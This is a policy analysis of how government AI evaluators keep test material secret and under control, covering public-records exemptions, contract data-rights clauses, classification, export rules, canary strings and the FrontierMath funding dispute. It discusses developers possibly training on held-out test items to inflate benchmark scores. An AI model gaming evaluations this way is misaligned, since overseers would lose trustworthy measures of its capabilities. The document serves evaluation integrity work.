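The statute on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) lets an agency withhold some results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the other party. CAISI has signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computation across organisations, according to NIST's *Announcement*. If CAISI signed one with a model developer, it could withhold some of its own test results on the same terms.

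The British Act covers more of contractors' files, because it applies to information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf. If AISI owns transcripts that remain on Quillback's servers, a requester could argue that Quillback holds them on AISI's behalf.

Britain also divides its exemptions for business information differently. Section 41 protects information that an authority obtained from someone else, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. It suits a developer's confidential manual better than scores that AISI computed. AISI could try to withhold the scores under section 43, which covers trade secrets and disclosures likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but it would also have to show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

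Section 22A protects information that comes from a continuing research program due to produce a published report, if early release would harm the program or certain related interests. It is also subject to the public interest test. AISI could use it for results it planned to publish, but less easily for tests it meant to keep secret permanently. Section 36, which covers harm to the effective conduct of public affairs, would fit secret test questions better.

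Delay limits the value of a successful request because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the records arrive. The American backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

### The refusal to release the testing framework

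The most prominent American request so far concerned the rules for testing. In early August 2026, leading AI companies agreed at a White House meeting to a voluntary framework for government review of their new models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. It had still not been released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

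The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the government's AI evaluation framework on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government now decides which models companies may release, when and to whom, "almost entirely in secret". The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

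Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. In a letter dated October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

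- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for internal and privileged documents.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on the framework's legal authority. It cited only the exemption for internal and privileged documents.
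- Messages to AI companies, 28 in all, naming "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, the 2015 law and business confidentiality, because it had derived the names from the companies' customer lists.

Classification and policy kept the framework secret, and data rights played no part in this refusal. The framework is the government's own document, and no contractor claimed to own it. The companies' confidentiality mattered only for the 28 messages.

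The Next Web gives the best argument for secrecy, which is that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and does not check. This is a good reason to withhold test methods and the scores that trigger concern, but a much weaker reason to withhold an explanation of the government's legal authority, because that explanation would not help anyone get a dangerous model past the tests.

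The government maintained that it could not separate any part of the 60 pages for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of November 6. A judge could still read the records in private and order the government to release any part that no exemption covers.

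## Keeping dangerous and held-out test material under control

An agency may lose control of a test even if it can refuse every public request for it, because the contractor that wrote the test usually has a copy. How much this matters and what the contract should say depend on why the agency wants the test kept secret.

### Two reasons for secrecy

Some test items could help someone cause harm. The answer key to a hard question about biological weapons may contain practical knowledge that is difficult to find elsewhere. The key and the rubric usually reveal more than the question does, and a transcript can reveal even more if the model ran without safeguards.

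Other items, such as mathematics problems, endanger nobody but lose their value once models have trained on them.

These risks need different precautions. A developer's safety team can reasonably read a dangerous item, because it has to teach its model to refuse such requests. A held-out item needs protection from the developer most of all. An agency can replace a held-out item that leaks, and it can publish held-out items once every strong model passes them. Dangerous information can't be recalled after a leak, and it remains dangerous. Many biology and cyber items need both kinds of protection.

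### Unlimited rights do not bind the contractor

The agency's unlimited rights in the 120 cyber tasks do not require Quillback to keep the tasks secret. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the company may publish them, as the standard civilian clause allows, or sell them to the developer whose model the agency plans to test next.

The defense clause on disclosure only partly closes this gap, because Quillback could still use the tasks internally, for example to train a model it is building for a customer.

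### The special works clause

Clause 52.227-17 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Rights in Data-Special Works* (2007), closes most of the gap. It gives the government the same unlimited rights, but the contractor may not "use, release, reproduce, distribute, or publish" anything it first produced under the contract without the contracting officer's written permission. Without that permission, Quillback could not sell the tasks to a developer, or even run them for another customer on its own computers.

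The agency can also take ownership of the copyright. Unless the officer has already let Quillback claim copyright, the officer can direct the company to assign it to the government, or to have whoever holds it, such as a freelance expert, do so. The clause includes this power, so the agency does not need a separate assignment clause like the Commerce Department's. Ownership is useful mainly against people who are not bound by the contract. If a website reposts the tasks, for example, the government can enforce its copyright against the operator, at least for tasks long enough to qualify.

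If the officer lets Quillback claim copyright, the government's licence covers public distribution of everything delivered, including software, so the software exception in the standard clause does not apply.

In return, Quillback must cover the government's losses if the material it supplies infringes a copyright, exposes a trade secret or invades someone's privacy. Quillback could therefore have to pay if an expert never signed over the rights to some of the questions. The agency must tell Quillback promptly about any such claim and let it take part in the defence.

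The ban is broad enough to obstruct the work. Read literally, it covers making a backup, and sending a prompt to a developer's server may count as a release. The clause exempts whatever the contract specifically allows, so the contract should list those acts as allowed.

The clause restricts only new material, so it does not cover Quillback's older question bank. It has no paragraph that passes the ban on to subcontractors. It also does not regulate where the contractor stores the material or require the contractor to return or delete it.

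### Whether the clause fits evaluation work

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Special works* section gives two main grounds for using the clause: the contract is primarily for producing data for the government's own use, or the agency has a specific need to limit the data's distribution and use. A contract for held-out test items fits either description.

The examples that follow are less helpful. One is software that is sensitive to an agency's mission and whose release could harm that mission or later purchases. The scripts that build Quillback's simulated networks fit this example well. Another is a compilation of data whose early release could prejudice later purchases, regulation or enforcement. A test suite resembles such a compilation, but the example excludes data from research, development or experimental work that the contractor performed. Transcripts and scores are experimental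 results in the ordinary sense. Quillback could argue that the tasks are also experimental results, since it had to try each one on models and human experts before delivering it.

The agency has the better argument, because these are only examples and the general ground about limiting distribution does not contain that exclusion. Its argument would be weaker against a university, because it generally may not restrict a university's reporting of basic or applied research.

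The *FAR Overhaul* text still prescribes this clause, at 27.409(e), for the same two situations. Contracting officers may have heard otherwise. The law firm PilieroMazza wrote in November 2025 that the clause survived the overhaul but that no rule prescribed it any longer. The firm may have relied on section 27.405-1, which no longer mentions the clause by number. That section now requires a contract primarily for special works to address the government's rights specifically, and it lets the contract set time limits on the contractor's use.

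An agency should apply the clause only to the parts that need it. If it covered Quillback's whole award, the company could not use its new scheduling code for other customers, even though that code reveals nothing about the test. The overhauled text allows two data clauses in one contract if the contract specifies which work each one covers. The tasks, keys, rubrics and transcripts could go under the special works clause, and everything else under the standard one.

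### Restraints that do not depend on the contract

Suppose that Quillback writes 300 virology questions at its own expense to sell to AI developers, and no government contract covers them. The table compares this set with an identical one that a civilian agency commissions.

| Restraint | Quillback pays for the set | An agency pays for the set |
|---|---|---|
| Special works clause | Does not apply | Applies if the contract includes it |
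| Classification | Unavailable unless the government acquires the set or control of it | Available if disclosure could damage national security |
| Restricted Data | Does not apply to biology | Does not apply to biology |
| Export controls | May apply until someone publishes the set | May apply until someone publishes the set |

**Classification.** *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an authorised official classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as system vulnerabilities or developing weapons of mass destruction. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause.

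Quillback's private set does not meet the first condition. The government could change that by buying the set outright. If it only licensed a copy, it would be less clear whether the set met the condition, because the order does not define control. But the government would have produced any scores that CAISI computed with the set, so an official could classify those scores while Quillback kept selling the questions.

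The commissioned set meets the first condition because Quillback produced it for the government. Officials could classify the whole set even if each question were harmless, as long as the collection revealed something the separate questions did not, such as which steps in making a weapon the government considers hardest. If Quillback believed an answer key needed classification, it would have to protect the key and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which would have 30 days to decide.

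Classification suits dangerous items better than held-out ones. The order does not list keeping a test out of training data among its categories. An agency could argue that a spoiled cyber test would leave the government unable to recognise a dangerous model, but that argument would hardly work for a mathematics test. Tests from allies are easier to classify. If AISI gave CAISI its tasks in confidence, the tasks would count as foreign government information, and the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information causes damage.

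An official can classify a test even after someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the government has already released it with proper authority. The agency must decide document by document, and its head, deputy head or designated senior official must personally take part in or direct the decisions. Classification normally expires after a set period, usually 10 years and at most 25, except for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

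In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". CAISI's mission, by contrast, is to lead unclassified evaluations, including those on biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Classification will therefore not cover many of its most sensitive test items, so they need to be protected by contract.

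**Restricted Data.** The executive order leaves nuclear secrets to the Atomic Energy Act. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. The definition does not depend on who wrote or paid for the data, so a privately written question about weapon design could be secret as soon as it is written.

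Courts have hardly tested how far this rule reaches. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A company that wants to write nuclear questions should still consult the Department of Energy first. Virology has no equivalent rule, so no law makes Quillback's private set secret, even though it can be as dangerous as a nuclear one.

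The Commerce Department's export rules cover some technical information needed to develop or produce listed items, which include certain pathogens and laboratory equipment. Sending this information abroad, or showing it to a foreign employee in the United States, may require a licence. The rules don't cover textbook questions, but they may cover an answer key that contains unpublished laboratory know-how, no matter who paid for it.

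But the rules exclude unclassified information that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Quillback might need a licence to send its answer key to AISI in confidence, but not to post the same key on the internet. The exclusion protects free speech and scientific exchange, but it makes export control a poor way to keep a private test secret. The State Department's separate rules for military items are stricter, because it has long maintained that publication itself can require approval.

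### How holders limit access in practice

Since the law leaves control of most private biology tests to their owners, the owners have set their own limits on access. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Its makers have not posted the questions publicly but have shared them with selected developers and researchers. This reduces the danger to the public, but it still gives the questions to companies whose models the test measures.

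WMDP, a 2024 benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, instead removed the most sensitive material and published the remaining 3,668 questions as an indirect measure of dangerous knowledge. This lets anyone check a model's score, but it also lets developers train on the questions. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, is mostly public but withholds about a fifth of its questions to detect models that have memorised the rest.

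Some benchmark authors also add a canary string, a long random sequence, to every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, it has probably trained on a file that contained it.

A canary string works only if developers cooperate and the string stays with the text. Someone who copies a single question into a forum post will usually leave the string behind. BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, carried a canary string, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had entered GPT-4's training data by mistake. A canary string also doesn't stop people from reading dangerous items in the file.

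A stronger method is for developers to submit their models to the evaluator. In July, NIST (2026) described such a program, called AITE, in which developers volunteer their models and NIST tests them in an isolated environment on unseen data. According to NIST, this lowers the risk that test data will contaminate training data. The three initial tasks focus on image analysis, not weapons, but the arrangement would suit any held-out test. The main drawback is that developers have to trust NIST with their models.

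CAISI is also looking for methods that require less trust from both sides. In March 2026 NIST announced that CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined would jointly research evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The partners will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or obtaining a copy (Collins, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). Typically, the researcher writes the analysis using made-up sample data. The data's owner then approves the code and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result.

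Testing a language model is harder than analysing a table because the model has to process the questions, so if it stays on the developer's servers, the questions have to go there. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps even the computer's operator from reading what runs inside. The agency would load the questions, the developer would load the model, and only the scores would come out. Both would have to trust the hardware, and someone would still have to read transcripts to find out why a model failed. NIST has announced the research but no results yet, and expects the findings to inform voluntary standards.

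If such methods work, an agency could let AISI or a second contractor use a test without giving either a copy. The agency would still need the right to let them use the test.

### FrontierMath: when a developer owns the test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. No government paid for it, but it shows what can happen when a company that makes models also pays for the test.

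Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its main funder. In December OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2 percent, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed problems had not known of OpenAI's role. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use them.

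Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

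OpenAI would therefore own the test without having the solutions to 50 of its problems, while Epoch would have a full copy. If CAISI had wanted to run FrontierMath itself, it would have needed OpenAI's permission, even to test a model from one of OpenAI's competitors.

Critics objected most to the lack of safeguards against training on the problems. Epoch had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not do so. One commenter in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, urged Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that o3 should face problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. The planned set of 50 problems would not have met that standard, because OpenAI would receive the questions. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve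 them or train its model on similar ones.

OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI defended the arrangement by saying that a benchmark of this quality was expensive, that it had approached several possible funders, and that those who commission work typically own it. It also said that withholding the solutions would let it test models independently. But it accepted that it should have told the contributing mathematicians more. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, but did not stop it from telling them that an AI company was paying.

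Later results give some evidence on whether access helped. Tier 4 is a harder set of 48 problems. OpenAI had 28 of them, and Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions of the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25 percent) and three of those OpenAI had (11 percent). If OpenAI had trained on its copy, one would expect the model to do better on the problems OpenAI had. The numbers are small, the withheld problems may have been easier, and the result concerns a later model than o3. Epoch could make this comparison only because it had withheld complete problems.

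Secrecy may also have kept outside mathematicians from finding many of the benchmark's errors sooner. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The benchmark now has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it. To catch such errors, an agency with a secret test should pay for an independent check of the answer keys by people bound to the same secrecy.

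### Terms for custody

An agency that wants to control the 120 tasks must write most of that control into the contract. The overhauled FAR directs agencies to specify any restrictions on how the contractor handles data, but it has no standard wording for restrictions on test material.

The terms should first define the protected material, which should include the network scripts, transcripts, rejected drafts and close variants as well as the tasks, keys and rubrics. If Quillback's experts wrote 200 tasks to produce the 120, the 80 rejected tasks might be almost as useful for training a model. The agency should also decide whether to protect the material from harmful use, use in training, or both.

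The contract should name the systems that may store the test material, limit access to listed people and require a log of who opens it. Dangerous answer keys should be kept apart from the questions, perhaps on computers with no internet connection.

The government's rules for controlled unclassified information could supply some of these requirements. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) created the category for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, so an agency would need such a basis before using the label for a test. Under a proposed FAR rule that the National Law Review describes, the government would identify the information and contractors would protect it to NIST's standards. Those standards cover computer security, so they would not stop Quillback from deliberately selling the tasks.

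**Copies.** Quillback should make only the copies it needs, including backups, and record where each one is. Giving each recipient slightly different wording in a few tasks can help trace a leak.

Test writers often try a draft question on a chatbot to see whether it is hard enough, which sends the question to the chatbot's developer before the test exists. The contract should specify which models the writers may use and require accounts whose terms forbid training on what customers submit. For the official test runs, the developer should promise in writing not to train on the prompts and to delete them by a set date. The agency should also ask about safety monitoring, because questions about weapons may trigger a review in which the developer's staff read them.

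**Subcontractors.** The special works clause does not extend its ban to subcontractors, so Quillback must put the same terms in its agreements with the experts. Each expert should see only the tasks they need. Experts may remember questions, so the agreement can forbid them to write close copies for a developer, at least until the agency retires the task. The agreement should also state who is paying and who will see the experts' work, which Epoch wished it had told its own experts.

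**Resale to developers.** The simplest contract term bans Quillback from selling protected tasks to anyone but lets it sell its harness freely. A framework such as Inspect makes the two easier to separate. The ban should also cover giving access to the tasks for free, since a developer might offer discounted computing time or early access to a model in return. Quillback should also disclose any money it receives from companies whose models it tests.

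For held-out items that are not dangerous, the ban could end on a fixed date or when the agency stops using them. If the agency then allows sales, it could require equal treatment of buyers. Epoch charges for the programs that check solutions to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a later collection of unsolved problems, but commits to offering access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Such a term would stop one developer from buying an advantage, though it would not keep a test secret. Dangerous items should have no automatic release date.

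The contract should set a deadline for Quillback and its subcontractors to return or delete every copy, including backups and logs, and to confirm in writing that they have done so. The deadline can conflict with Quillback's duty under clause 52.227-16 to keep data that the agency may still order, but the contracting officer can waive that duty for specified items.

The officer should not have Quillback delete its copy until the agency has received the tasks, keys and scripts and run the complete test on its own machines. If a file is found missing after the deletion, nobody will be able to run the test, even though the agency owns it.
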